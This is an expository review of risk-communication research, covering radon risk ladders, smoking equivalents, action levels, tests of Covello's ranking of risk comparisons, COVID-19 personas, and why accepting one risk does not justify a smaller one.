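In *Effect of Risk Ladder Format on Risk Perception*, Keller, Siegrist and Visschers (2009) tested whether showing smoking equivalents on a risk ladder helps. They drew a random sample of 257 people from the general population and measured their numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Each person saw a low, medium or high radon risk on a ladder with or without smoking equivalents.

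With the smoking equivalents, people of both high and low numeracy generally gave the three risks different ratings. Without them, people of low numeracy distinguished much less between the risks than people of high numeracy did. *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1993) proposes seven criteria for a good risk message, one of which is that people can tell a larger risk from a smaller one. By that criterion, the smoking equivalents improved the message for people of low numeracy.

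The result is somewhat uncertain because the study split 257 people into twelve groups of about 21, and the interaction behind the conclusion was only just statistically significant. Other studies found little effect. Dinzart's participants had an average threat score of 16.3 with a smoking comparison and 15.4 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* mentions a 1991 study by Weinstein and Sandman that found virtually no differences between explaining radon risk with various comparisons and explaining it with none.

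The studies may not conflict. Dinzart showed everybody the same level of fibronite, so he could test only whether a smoking comparison raised or lowered concern overall. A comparison might make people more worried about high levels and less worried about low ones, which his design would have missed. Also, 84% of his participants were college graduates, and Keller and colleagues found that highly numerate people could distinguish the levels fairly well without help.

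In *Using a Familiar Risk Comparison Within a Risk Ladder*, Keller (2011) used an eye tracker to record where 68 people looked while they interpreted a risk level on a ladder with a smoking comparison. Less numerate people spent longer looking at the ladder as a whole (a correlation of −0.28 between numeracy and viewing time). More numerate people processed the risk number that applied to them more efficiently (a correlation of 0.34). Both relationships are fairly weak, but they suggest that a crowded ladder takes more effort for less numerate readers, the people the smoking comparison is supposed to help. A designer who adds a smoking comparison to a ladder should therefore probably remove something else.

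Smokers and non-smokers may read the same rung differently. Someone who has smoked ten cigarettes a day for years and feels well may find "8 cigarettes a day" reassuring, while someone who has avoided cigarettes because of the danger may find it alarming. There is almost no evidence on this. Only seven of Dinzart's participants were regular smokers, and only two of those saw a smoking comparison. Both had a threat score of 8, the lowest in the experiment. This fits the idea that smokers find the comparison reassuring, but two people are far too few to establish it.

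The comparison may also be inaccurate for both smokers and people who never smoked. By CDC's conversion, 20 pCi/L of radon would equal 40 cigarettes a day, or two packs, which Dinzart's ladder puts at a risk of 100 in 1,000. EPA's summary gives a similar risk from 20 pCi/L for the general population, 110 in 1,000, but 36 in 1,000 for people who never smoked and 260 in 1,000 for smokers. The comparison therefore makes radon look nearly three times as dangerous as it is to people who never smoked, and less than half as dangerous as it is to smokers.

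The equivalents also become unfamiliar towards the top of a ladder. The highest level on the American Lung Association's *Know Your Number* chart, 100 pCi/L, corresponds to 200 cigarettes a day, or about one every five minutes for someone awake for 16 hours. Most readers can't judge how dangerous that is, beyond knowing that it must be very dangerous.

The EPA avoids most of these problems by giving smokers and people who never smoked separate charts and by using accidents as reference risks. Drowning and house fires are less closely related to lung cancer than smoking is, but they mean much the same to both groups.

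### The action level and the advice

In a study for the EPA published in 1989, Weinstein, Sandman and a colleague tested seven ways of presenting radon and asbestos risks. According to Baker, four of the seven included an action level. People who saw one were more likely to plan to do what the chart recommended, so people above the action level were more ready to act than people below it. *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* lists three things that improved explanations in this research: an action level, explicit advice for several exposure levels, and a ladder that put the reader's result near the top to raise concern or near the bottom to lower it.

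Baker tested whether an action level could cancel out the effect of position. He drew some ladders without an action level, some with one just above the reader's own level, and some with one just below. Each of the six groups had thirteen people, and he calculated the average threat score for each group.

| Action level on the ladder | Reader's level a quarter of the way up | Reader's level three quarters of the way up |
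|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 16.3 |
| Just above the reader's level | 11.9 | 13.7 |
| Just below the reader's level | 11.5 | 16.1 |

People were less worried when an action level showed that their reading was under the limit, as intended. But people whose reading was over the limit were not significantly more worried than people whose reading was under it. The lowest score came from people whose reading was over the limit but near the bottom of the ladder. With only thirteen people in each group, that could easily be chance, and the overall test for an interaction between position and action level was not significant. Still, the table contains no evidence that an action level protects readers from the effect of position.

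Baker suggested that people may treat any level close to the limit as equally threatening, whether it is above or below. That would be sensible, since a reading just over the limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it.

Many people wrongly treat the action level as the point where danger begins. EPA complained that many Americans presume a radon level below 4 pCi/L is safe, especially when buying and selling houses. On EPA's figures, 7 in 1,000 people who never smoked could get lung cancer from a lifetime at 4 pCi/L, and 4 in 1,000 could get it at 2 pCi/L. Reducing radon from 4 to 2 pCi/L therefore removes less than half the risk.

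The mistake is understandable, because the chart doesn't show where the number 4 comes from. *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* points out that advice about radon depends largely on how far repairs can reduce it. That is why EPA can recommend repairs at 4 pCi/L to both smokers and people who never smoked, although the risk is nearly nine times greater for smokers. Someone who never smoked is at less risk at 20 pCi/L, the top of the chart, than a smoker is at 4.

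The wording of the advice matters as well. Johnson and Fisher (1989), in *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment*, studied about 2,300 homes in New York State where a state agency had installed radon monitors. The homeowners received their own readings, so the risk was real. They were also sent one of several brochures. Some brochures told people what to do, and others encouraged them to weigh their own situation. Some gave the risks as numbers, and others described them in words.

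Homeowners who received direct instructions were more likely to place their home correctly on a coloured risk chart. But Johnson and Fisher counted a placement as correct only if it matched the average risk for the home's reading. One of the advisory brochures showed people how to adjust that average to their own exposure, so someone who was rarely at home might have adjusted it correctly and been marked wrong.

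No brochure was best at everything. The advisory brochure without numbers improved scores on a radon quiz the most. The brochures with numbers did the most to bring people's estimates of their risk into line with scientific estimates. Direct instructions, and EPA's own brochure, reduced how much people would pay for further information, which could mean they were satisfied or had stopped thinking about radon. The researchers had asked everyone to wait for a full year's readings before making repairs, so the results do not show which brochure led people to fix their homes.

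### Choices that are not neutral

Sandman and colleagues concluded that communicators can design ladders to emphasise particular features of a risk. Weinstein and colleagues, in the 1991 report that Baker quotes, acknowledged that some observers regard doing this on purpose as "risk propaganda". But even a designer who doesn't want to influence anyone has to choose where to put the top rung.

One apparently neutral rule is to cover the whole range of levels that a house might have. If a linear ladder went up to 100 pCi/L, the highest level on the American Lung Association's chart, the average house would be just above the floor and the action level would be only a twenty-fifth of the way up. A reading of 10, at which EPA advises repairs, would be a tenth of the way up. A ladder that stopped at 13.3 would alarm householders with that reading more, but it would leave out the worst houses. A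 logarithmic ladder could include every house and still separate the low readings, but it would make a reading of 100 look only a little worse than a reading of 50.

Leaving out the ladder also influences readers. In the 1989 study, people who saw no ladder seemed to react as though any amount of radon or asbestos were a serious problem. In the nuclear waste story, people given only a number were about as worried by a risk of 1 in a million as by one of 1 in 100,000. A company could frighten its customers about a competitor's product by publishing a small risk with nothing to compare it to.

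A designer can at least choose the ladder's top and bottom before knowing any reader's level, and print the reasons beside it. EPA, for example, could state what share of American homes has a level above the top rung. People would still respond to height, but they could see that their position depends partly on where the designer chose to end the ladder.

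## Choosing the reference risk

A risk ladder can show several reference risks, but a doctor or plant manager who explains a risk aloud may have time for only one. Much of the research on which one to pick starts from the ranking in Covello, Sandman and Slovic's 1988 manual for chemical plant managers.

### The ranking in the manual

In *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, Covello and colleagues divided comparisons into 14 kinds and sorted these into five ranks, with those they expected residents to accept most readily at the top. Most of their examples concern a factory that releases a pollutant they call air toxic X.

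| Rank | What the speaker compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times | The risk is 40% lower than before the factory installed scrubbers |
| 1 | A risk and a standard | Emissions are slightly under the limit in the new, stricter EPA standard |
| 1 | Different estimates of the same risk | The company's estimate, the government's, and that of the Sierra Club, an environmental group |
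| 2 | Doing something and not doing it | The risk with the newest emission controls and without them |
| 2 | Different solutions to the same problem | Burning the waste and putting it in a landfill |
| 2 | The same risk in different places | The problem is a fifth as serious as Denver's |
| 3 | The average risk and the peak | The risk on an average day is a thousandth of the risk on the day a valve failed |
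| 3 | One source of a harm and all its sources | The emissions account for 0.03% of the community's lung cancer risk |
| 4 | Risk and cost | Saving a life by controlling air toxic X costs more than saving one by controlling particulates |
| 4 | Risk and benefit | Hospitals use the factory's product to sterilise surgical instruments |
| 4 | Risk at work and risk in the community | Residents take in far less air toxic X than the factory's workers |
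| 4 | Different risks from the same source | Air toxic X is no more serious than air toxic Y, which residents have long accepted |
| 4 | Different causes of the same illness | Air toxic X causes far less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Air toxic X is less dangerous than the peanut butter that parents feed their children |

Covello and colleagues ranked the kinds of comparison by how far each seems to prejudge whether the risk is acceptable. Even sceptical residents tend to find a comparison of this year's emissions with last year's relevant, because they can see why a manager would make it. But they can see no reason for him to bring up peanut butter except to stop them objecting. Covello and colleagues therefore advise managers to use high-ranking comparisons whenever possible, though they accept that a low-ranking one is sometimes the only way to make a point.

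They also think some unrelated risks are worse choices than others. Food additives have little to do with a factory, but a manager who uses them at least isn't ignoring the differences between risks that people care about most. Driving without a seat belt is a worse choice, because the driver chooses, knows about and controls the risk, while the factory's neighbours probably feel that they do none of these. Peanut butter may be worse still. It can contain aflatoxin, a poison from mould that can cause cancer, but few people think of it as dangerous, so the manager will seem patronising and hard to believe. People who don't know that peanut butter carries a risk also can't use it to judge another one.

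The ranking was based on experience, not a test, and parts of it fit the rationale badly. In one top-ranked model sentence, residents are told that the factory workers' exposure is well below the level that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator, considers safe. That sentence contains a judgement that the risk is acceptable. Covello and colleagues presumably ranked it highly because the judgement comes from a regulator rather than the company, but that only helps if the audience trusts the regulator.

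The top-ranked comparisons are also poor at conveying how large a risk is. Saying that a risk fell by 40%, or was "cut in half", leaves out how large it was to begin with. Giving three rival estimates shows how much the experts disagree, but doesn't help a listener who can't interpret even one small probability. Comparisons with unrelated risks rank lowest, but they are the only kind for which a speaker can nearly always find an example familiar to the audience.

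### Tests of the ranking

In *What Do We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues tested the ranking. Johnson's *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (2003) describes the design. Each participant imagined having a friend in another town who managed an ethylene oxide factory and wanted to explain its risks to local residents in a talk. The friend asked for advice on 14 statements, one for each kind of comparison. Participants rated each statement on how clear it was, whether it gave residents information they needed, whether it would build trust, whether it would reassure them, and whether the friend should include it.

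People's average ratings of the statements did not correlate with the ranking in Covello and colleagues' manual. The unrelated risks, which should have come last according to the manual, did fairly well.

Slovic and colleagues, two of whom had helped to write the manual, found this surprising and gave several reasons for caution. Roth and colleagues had tested only one scenario, in which nobody was angry with the factory, and only one set of statements, the ones in the manual. The statement about unrelated risks also included a note that it was meant only to put the risk in context, which many such comparisons leave out. Slovic and colleagues predicted that comparisons with unrelated risks would do worse as the setting became more hostile.

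Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's Department of Environmental Protection, tested that prediction. Some of his participants read the original scenario, and others read one in which the factory was in their own town, people there were in conflict over its safety, and the manager was a stranger. The manual's ranking did not predict the ratings in either scenario. Nor did it predict them among participants who felt angry when they read the scenario, lived near industry, or had neighbours who were angry about pollution. On average, participants rated all 14 kinds of comparison positively.

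In a further experiment, Johnson removed material other than comparisons from the statements, such as promises to reduce the risk, in case people had been responding to that instead. The ranking still failed, both for the whole sample and for most individuals. For some participants he also added a sentence telling residents that they should accept the risk, but this did not lower the ratings.

These experiments are strong evidence against the exact order of the 14 kinds, but weaker evidence that comparisons with unrelated risks are harmless. Each of Johnson's experiments had hundreds of participants, but for the ranking tests he relied largely on volunteers from groups such as parent-teacher associations and the Scouts. They read about an imaginary conflict on paper, whereas somebody at a public meeting hears the comparison from the manager, among neighbours who may already be angry. Johnson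 mentions some anecdotal evidence that people react better to written comparisons than to spoken ones. If that is right, the experience behind the manual and the results of the experiments could both be accurate.

The ratings also varied widely between people, so a comparison with a good average rating may still annoy a sizeable minority. At a meeting, a few annoyed people can strongly influence everyone else.

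### What people ask for

Johnson also held two focus groups, with 22 people in all, whose views were much closer to the manual's. Without prompting, participants objected to comparisons between unlike things, such as industrial pollution and smoking. They wanted comparisons between similar things, such as tap water and bottled water, or different ways of generating electricity.

They were uneasy or hostile about comparisons involving the activities of companies and governments, because they felt they had no control over those decisions. But they wanted comparisons to help with their own decisions, such as what water to drink or what to do about radon. This distinction may matter more than the manual's ranks, because people with no choice to make have little use for a comparison and may reasonably suspect that it is meant to keep them quiet.

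Twenty-two people are too few to show how common these views are, and people in a group influence one another. Johnson therefore checked one of the requests in experiments with random samples of customers from two water companies. He sent them mock water quality reports that used real data. Some compared the customers' tap water with bottled water, some compared it with other companies' water, and some had no comparison.

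Customers said they wanted such comparisons from their own water company. The comparison with other companies improved their opinion of their water's quality, but the comparison with bottled water did not. Neither comparison reduced their concern about its safety or changed their plans to buy bottled water or treat their water at home. Their existing attitudes to tap water and to the company mattered more. So people may want a comparison even when it doesn't change their behavior.

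Johnson and Caron Chess examined comparisons with a standard, which the manual puts in the top rank. About half of the people they surveyed near factories doubted that government would set pollution limits properly. In an experiment, they described a chemical in a drinking water source at a level just above or just below the standard. After treatment, the level was either just below the standard or half of it. Participants were very concerned, and equally so in every case.

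As with radon, it is sensible to react alike to levels just above and just below a limit, but it is harder to justify reacting in the same way to a level near the limit and a level half as high. By Weinstein and Sandman's criterion that people should be able to tell a larger risk from a smaller one, the comparison with a standard failed. The likely reason is that a standard means little to people who doubt that it was set to protect them. (A radon action level is different, because it comes with advice that householders can follow.)

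Johnson concluded from his studies that people care far more about what someone is doing to reduce a risk than about its size. They responded particularly well to promises to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk. A factory manager who has prepared a careful comparison may therefore find that residents would rather hear how he plans to make the factory safer.

### People as reference risks

In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), Freeman, Kerr and other Cambridge researchers, including David Spiegelhalter, studied how best to tell people their chance of dying if they caught COVID-19. They asked people how they already thought about the risk, instead of ranking comparisons in advance. They interviewed members of the public and doctors in the summer of 2020, and ran four online surveys with a total of 5,520 participants in the UK.

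Seven of the eight interviewees who discussed seasonal flu found it a useful comparison. Five of six thought the risk of accidental injury was irrelevant. Seven of eight had trouble with comparisons to imaginary cases, such as themselves without their health conditions. Three of eight misread statements about their place in the population, for example by taking "75% of people have a higher risk than you" to mean that they had a 75% chance of dying.

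Interviewees rarely used numbers unless asked. Half of them instead described the sort of person at high or low risk, such as somebody old or somebody in good health. Freeman and colleagues therefore tried using short descriptions of people, called personas, as reference risks. One persona was a 30-year-old white man with no underlying health conditions, whose risk they gave as 0.1%.

In one experiment, 700 people rated five risks, from 0.1% to 20%, on a slider that ran from "very low risk" to "very high risk". Some saw only the number, and others also read a description of the person who faced the risk. For one group, the researchers mismatched the descriptions and the numbers, giving a risk of 0.1% to an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition, and a risk of 20% to a healthy 30-year-old. People rated the old man's risk as higher, although the number was 200 times smaller.

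They had good reason to distrust those numbers, which were wrong. But the result also shows that people can rely on a description instead of the number it was meant to explain. They might well ignore a true figure in the same way if it contradicted what they expected.

The personas also had a clear benefit, because they made people's judgement depend less on how the number was written. People who saw only numbers rated a risk as higher when it was written as a frequency, such as 10 in 1,000, than as a percentage. Among people who also read a description, there was no significant overall difference between the two formats.

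Personas are useful because people know roughly who is in more danger but not how much danger anyone is in. When Freeman and colleagues asked people to estimate the risks, they generally put the personas in the right order. Yet many put the chance of death for the person with no risk factors at around 5% to 20%, which is at least fifty times too high if 0.1% is right. A persona can correct that mistake only if it comes with a number, which shows people how large the risks they already have in mind are.

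The largest experiment tested complete designs for a results page. About 2,500 people each imagined being told they had a risk of 0.01%, 0.1%, 2% or 20%. Some saw a scale with no reference risk, some saw a scale that also showed the risk from flu, and some saw a scale that showed the risks for people of different ages. Others saw a text-only page with the risks by age, or a scale that gave the chance of survival.

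The planned comparisons between these designs showed no significant differences in how likely people thought death was, how worried they were, how well they thought the page communicated, or how concerned they were about activities such as eating in a restaurant. Before correction for the number of tests, the plain scale scored slightly higher on communication (3.27) than the scales with ages (3.17) or flu (3.16). The flu comparison had mixed effects on whether people could report the risk correctly, and made no difference to whether they would worry more about COVID-19 than about flu.

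Yet when people ranked all five designs, they preferred the scale with ages. So the evidence for personas over other causes of death comes mostly from interviews and preferences. The experiments show that personas strongly affect people's judgement, but not that people understand a page better with personas.

The reference risks on the page may have had little effect partly because people's worry depended only weakly on the risk itself. Those who imagined a 20% risk gave an average worry score of 5.23 out of 7 for the everyday activities, compared with 4.52 for those who imagined a 0.01% risk, even though the first risk is 2,000 times larger. Some of the worry may have been about infecting other people, which would not depend on a person's own chance of dying.

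The Cambridge researchers' preference for linear scales comes from the same study. In the interviews, 21 of 29 people found a logarithmic scale confusing or thought it misrepresented the risks. One objected that it made 12% look higher than it was. But in an experiment, people who saw a 12% risk on a logarithmic scale rated it at 40.5 out of 100, and those who saw it on a linear scale rated it at 38.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is surprising given the location effect that Sandman and colleagues found, since 12% appears higher on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one.

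Trust in the information was 4.22 out of 7 with the linear scale and 4.01 with the logarithmic one. Freeman and colleagues describe this difference as significant in their discussion, but their test gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The case for the linear scale therefore depends mainly on the interviews.

Their experiment on ways of writing numbers shows more definitely that the reference risk needs the same format as the target risk. People rated the same risk about 30 points higher out of 100 when it was written as "1 in X" than when it was written as a percentage. If a doctor described the risk of an operation as "1 in 20" and the risk of leaving the illness alone as "5%", many patients would probably think the operation was more dangerous, although the risks are equal.

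### What the health reviews add

Making Numbers Meaningful is a large review of research on how to present numbers about health. It covers studies published up to 2020, so it does not include the Cambridge study. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025, *MDM Policy & Practice*) covers how people react to reading about a single probability. It draws 466 findings from 161 articles.

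They counted 42 findings on how adding context to a probability affects how large or worrying it seems. Only 11 concerned what people did or intended to do, 8 which format they preferred, 6 whether they could tell different probabilities apart, and 2 trust. "Context" here covers more than reference risks, so there are presumably fewer findings on risk comparisons.

Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence for only three influences on health behaviour or intentions: writing a probability as "1 in X", adding an anecdote, and describing an outcome as a gain or a loss. Comparisons with other risks are not among them, though this does not prove that they have no effect on behaviour, because there has been little research on the question. But the review gives doctors no good evidence that a comparison with driving will change what patients do.

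Personas and anecdotes both pair a number with a person. A persona only describes who faces the risk, while an anecdote describes what happened to somebody, and one vivid death can make a rare event seem common. A speaker using a persona can probably avoid this effect by leaving out what happened to the person.

### Liking, understanding and deciding

Researchers often ask people whether they find a comparison clear or helpful. Good ratings matter because people may reject information they find insulting. But people can like a comparison without understanding the risk any better, and better understanding may not improve their decisions.

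Researchers can test understanding with questions that have right answers, such as how many people in 10,000 would die or which of two risks is larger. It is harder to say what counts as a better decision. Waters, Foust and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices in Risk Communication*, distinguish two cases. Health agencies advise everyone not to smoke, so a comparison that leads more smokers to quit has improved their decisions. Whether a woman should have a mammogram in her forties depends partly on what she values. If a comparison doubled the number of women who accepted one, that alone wouldn't show whether it had helped or misled them.

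Some ways of presenting a risk do better on one of these measures and worse on another. *Evidence-based risk communication* (2014), a review of 84 articles, concludes that patients understand a treatment's benefit more accurately when told the absolute reduction in risk, but seem more likely to accept the treatment when told the relative reduction. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, report a similar pattern and conclude that no format is best for every outcome and that communicators must first decide which outcome they want.

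The ranking experiments by Roth and colleagues and by Johnson mainly measured what people thought of the comparisons. In the experiment with the shortened statements, Johnson also asked people to judge the factory's risks and benefits. The comparisons made the benefits seem larger but did not significantly change how large the risks seemed. A plant manager can learn from these experiments which sentences volunteers would approve of, but not which would give residents the most accurate idea of the risk. The manual's ranking has the same limit because it is also about what audiences will accept.

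The public does not always want neutral information. In the Cambridge study's last survey, 63% of respondents leaned towards a national COVID-19 tool that would persuade people to change their behaviour, and most of that group wanted it to make people more cautious. A speaker could therefore claim public support for choosing a frightening reference risk, but people who want others to be frightened into caution may not want to be frightened themselves.

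### Which reference risk to use

When the audience has a decision to make, the most useful reference risks are usually the risks of their other options. Suppose that an operation carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of death, and that leaving the illness untreated carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of death each year. Even a patient with only a rough sense of these numbers can see that the operation is much safer. Telling the patient that the operation is about as risky as driving 7,400 miles in Britain gives them some idea of the size of the risk but doesn't help them decide whether to have the operation.

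The case for comparing options comes more from this reasoning than from experiments, though it also fits what Johnson's focus groups asked for. Covello and colleagues warn that a speaker must not leave out options safer than the one he favours.

When the aim is only to convey the size of a risk, the same hazard at other levels is a good reference. The Cambridge study's personas were references of this kind, since each showed a risk of dying from COVID-19. The radon and nuclear waste experiment gives some support from a different field, since a comparison with normal background radiation had about as much effect as a full chart. People have less to object to in such a comparison because it doesn't treat two different dangers as alike.

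Advice is divided on whether to compare a risk with other causes of death. Waters and colleagues suggest comparing someone's risk with the average person's, or with other hazards such as heart disease or car accidents, only when the aim is to persuade rather than inform. They warn that comparisons with other hazards can seem condescending. But *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, recommends giving the chance of dying over the next ten years from the disease, from other major causes and from all causes together.

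The guide's advice makes sense for the prevention and screening decisions it covers. Suppose a screening test would cut a patient's ten-year chance of dying from a cancer from 4 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and the chance of dying from any cause is 100 in 1,000. The test would reduce that total to 99 in 1,000 at best. Patients need the total to see how much the test could improve their survival, so the other causes of death are part of the decision. In the Cambridge interviews, by contrast, the risk of an accident didn't affect what people could do about COVID-19.

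Unrelated everyday risks are best used only when no closer comparison would mean anything to the audience, as may happen with a new kind of risk or a very small one. The experiments give no reason to ban such comparisons in writing, especially if the text explains that they are only meant to show size. The reference risk should be close in size to the target risk, and the audience should already know that it is a risk. It also helps to use two reference risks, one larger than the target and one smaller. The table shown to the asbestos jurors compared asbestos only with larger risks, so it could hardly have made anyone more worried.

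The evidence is thinnest for the smallest risks. The lowest risk in the Cambridge experiments was 1 in 10,000, five times the operation's risk of 1 in 50,000. Freeman and colleagues say that smaller risks may need different formats.

Slovic and colleagues concluded from Roth's results that communicators should test their messages, because they can't predict how people will interpret them. A useful test would give some readers the true target risk and others a risk ten times larger, with the same reference risk beside it. If both groups were equally worried, the comparison would not be helping them judge the size of the risk. Asking a few readers whether they like the comparison would be easier, but it wouldn't show whether it helps them.

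## Why accepting one risk does not make a smaller one acceptable

A reference risk can be accurate, familiar and close in size to the target risk, and the speaker can still use it to support a bad argument. The manager who tells residents that their drive to the meeting was riskier than his factory's emissions seems to be making an acceptability claim, which residents could write out like this:

1. You accept the risk of driving.
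2. The emissions are less likely to kill you than driving is.
3. So you should accept the emissions.

*Fallacies of risk* (Curry, 2013) reproduces part of an essay by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who calls this pattern the sheer size fallacy and considers it one of the most common in debates about risk. In one of his examples, a speaker tells people to accept a chemical because it is less dangerous than lightning, although nobody has agreed to the risk of being struck by lightning.

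*Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1989 report, compares driving, which killed about 240 Americans per million a year, with an imagined hazard that kills 10 per million. If that hazard is the factory, a resident faces 240 micromorts a year from driving and 10 from the emissions. The first two steps of the argument could then both be true, but the conclusion needs several more premises, and each is doubtful.

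### The hidden premises

The argument works only if people accept the danger of driving rather than merely put up with it. A nurse who lives ten miles from her hospital on a road with no bus may drive because she would otherwise lose her job, but still wear a seat belt and vote for a councillor who promises a safer junction. Howard's 25-year-old would similarly pay up to $656 a year to get rid of his risk from motor vehicles. Both accept the journey, danger included, because they need to travel. Hansson makes the general point that people nearly always accept a risk only as part of a package that includes its benefits and whatever else comes with them.

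The argument also works only if the probability of death is all that matters about a risk. Suppose that two plants each kill 10 people per million a year on average, one through scattered illnesses and the other through a rare explosion that would destroy a whole town. Many people would object more to the second plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives a more extreme case, in which someone might prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, although the first means twice as many expected deaths. That preference breaks a rule of minimising expected deaths, but the entry treats it as reasonable caution. A count of deaths also leaves out other harms, such as the asthma that a plant's emissions might cause.

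Residents may reasonably doubt the company's estimate. Officials can count road deaths, but the company has to estimate deaths from its emissions. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, points out that for non-experts the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. If residents think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the true figure is a hundred times the company's 10 micromorts a year, their expected risk is 109 micromorts a year (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000).

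The benefits would also have to be equal and go to the same people. The driver who takes the risk of a journey also gets to the meeting. Hansson describes a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population may outweigh the harm to health, although its neighbours bear all the harm and receive only a small share of the benefits. Suppose that the manager's plant has 10,000 neighbours and earns its owners and customers $5 million a year. The neighbours' combined risk is 100,000 micromorts a year, or 0.1 expected deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's 2011 value of $6.20 a micromort, that risk is valued at $620,000. The total benefit is about eight times as large, but each neighbour bears $62 worth of risk a year and may get nothing in return.

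Hansson contrasts this way of adding up risks and benefits with mainstream economics, which doesn't let one person's gain make up for a loss to someone who hasn't agreed to it. Under the economic rule, a poor resident cannot take money from a rich one just because she needs it more. Adding up risks and benefits, however, would let the rich resident endanger her if he gains enough from it.

The argument also ignores whether a safer alternative exists. Suppose a new filter would cut the risk from the emissions from 10 micromorts a year per neighbour to 1, at a cost of $200,000 a year. It would remove 90,000 micromorts a year, worth $558,000 at the same valuation, so the company ought to install it. The danger of driving doesn't enter into that calculation. The National Research Council gives the example of a homeowner whose risk of dying in a fire is about a tenth of the risk from driving,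 which is no reason to neglect a faulty stove. Hansson likewise says that anyone deciding about a pesticide should compare it with the pesticides or methods that could replace it.

Consent to one risk does not carry over to others. A patient who agrees to an anaesthetic at 10 micromorts has not agreed to a second one so that medical students can practise, and the hospital would wrong her by giving it without asking, even though it is no more dangerous than the first. People who drive also keep their right to object to other risks. Drivers do endanger others, but they do this to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a justification based on this exchange, in which one person may drive and endanger a second because the second may drive and endanger the first, but the neighbours have no such arrangement with the factory.

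Finally, the new risk would have to replace the old one. Residents who stay near the plant will keep driving, so their total rises from 240 to 250 micromorts a year. If the first factory's argument were sound, it would also justify a second factory with the same emissions, and a third. Twenty-four such factories would together double residents' total risk from 240 to 480 micromorts a year, even though each added only a twenty-fourth of the risk of driving.

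Opponents of a plant can make the same mistake in reverse by arguing that because the government has banned a smaller risk, it must ban this one. Hansson calls this the converse sheer size fallacy. A government may sensibly ban a small risk that brings no benefit and allow a larger one that comes with something people need.

### What people weigh besides size

Researchers have also tried to find out which features of a risk affect people's willingness to accept it. Starr, an American engineer, used accident statistics to do this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had reached acceptable balances between benefits and risks by trial and error, so the death rates people lived with showed what they would accept. He plotted the chance of death per hour of exposure against the benefit in dollars. He concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks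 roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that acceptable risk rose roughly as the cube of the benefit.

If that ratio applied to yearly risks, someone who accepted 240 micromorts a year from an activity she chose would accept only 0.24 from a factory. Emissions that exposed her to 10 micromorts a year would then be about forty times over her limit. But Starr counted motor vehicles among the involuntary risks, presumably because most people can't easily avoid them. By Starr's classification, the manager who mentions driving is comparing two involuntary risks.

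Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* (1975) reworked Starr's data and concluded that any numerical ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk was speculative. Starr's involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had not calculated a benefit for natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. When Otway and Cohen fitted a curve to the other three, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, compared with the 1.8 power for voluntary activities. The ratio between the two curves therefore changes about eighteenfold each time the benefit doubles, so no single figure can describe it.

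Small changes in the assumptions also moved the points a long way. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 using a different method. They also objected to the approach more generally, because accident statistics measure how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people thought it was when they took part.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues instead asked 76 people to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each should be. The participants, recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, generally thought the current risks were too high. This undermines both Starr's method and the manager's claim that his audience accepts driving, since people may want to reduce a death rate they live with.

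As Starr had found, people would tolerate more risk for a larger benefit. But voluntariness was only one of several features that seemed to matter, along with how familiar a risk was and how much control people had over it. The group surveyed was small and far from typical of the American public, so the exact ratings mean little. But when Americans rated the same kinds of hazard almost forty years later, they ranked them in practically the same order, and voluntariness and control had become more important.

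In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic grouped these features into two factors. One is dread, which is high for hazards that people feel they can't control, that could kill many people at once, or whose benefits go to somebody else. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. The higher a hazard scored for dread, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. An invisible pollutant that may take decades to cause illness would probably score higher than driving on both factors.

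These findings describe how people judge risks, and people could be mistaken. Some of the features clearly deserve weight, since whether someone chose a risk and whether she gets anything in return are ordinary ethical considerations. Newness matters partly because estimates for new hazards are less certain, so a regulator who had already allowed for that uncertainty would be wrong to count it again. Dread is harder to assess, because fear is unpleasant and therefore a harm, but it may rest on false beliefs that better information would correct. A speaker can fairly try to correct those beliefs, but he would still have to answer the objections about choice and fairness.

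### What defenders of comparisons get right

Some economists and engineers who compare unrelated risks want the government to spend money where it prevents more deaths. Zeckhauser and Viscusi complain in *Risk Within Reason* that American regulation imposes strict and expensive emission standards while ignoring haphazard work at nuclear weapons plants. They argue that unless governments correct such imbalances, people will pay too much for smaller gains in health than they could have had.

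The filter, for example, would prevent 0.09 deaths a year for $200,000. The same money spent on roads would save 2.5 lives, at Dobell's figure from about 1980 of up to $80,000 for each life saved through better highway engineering. A regulator who could fund only one of the two should choose the roads, even though the filter is worth its cost. Seeing this difference requires a common measure, such as deaths or micromorts.

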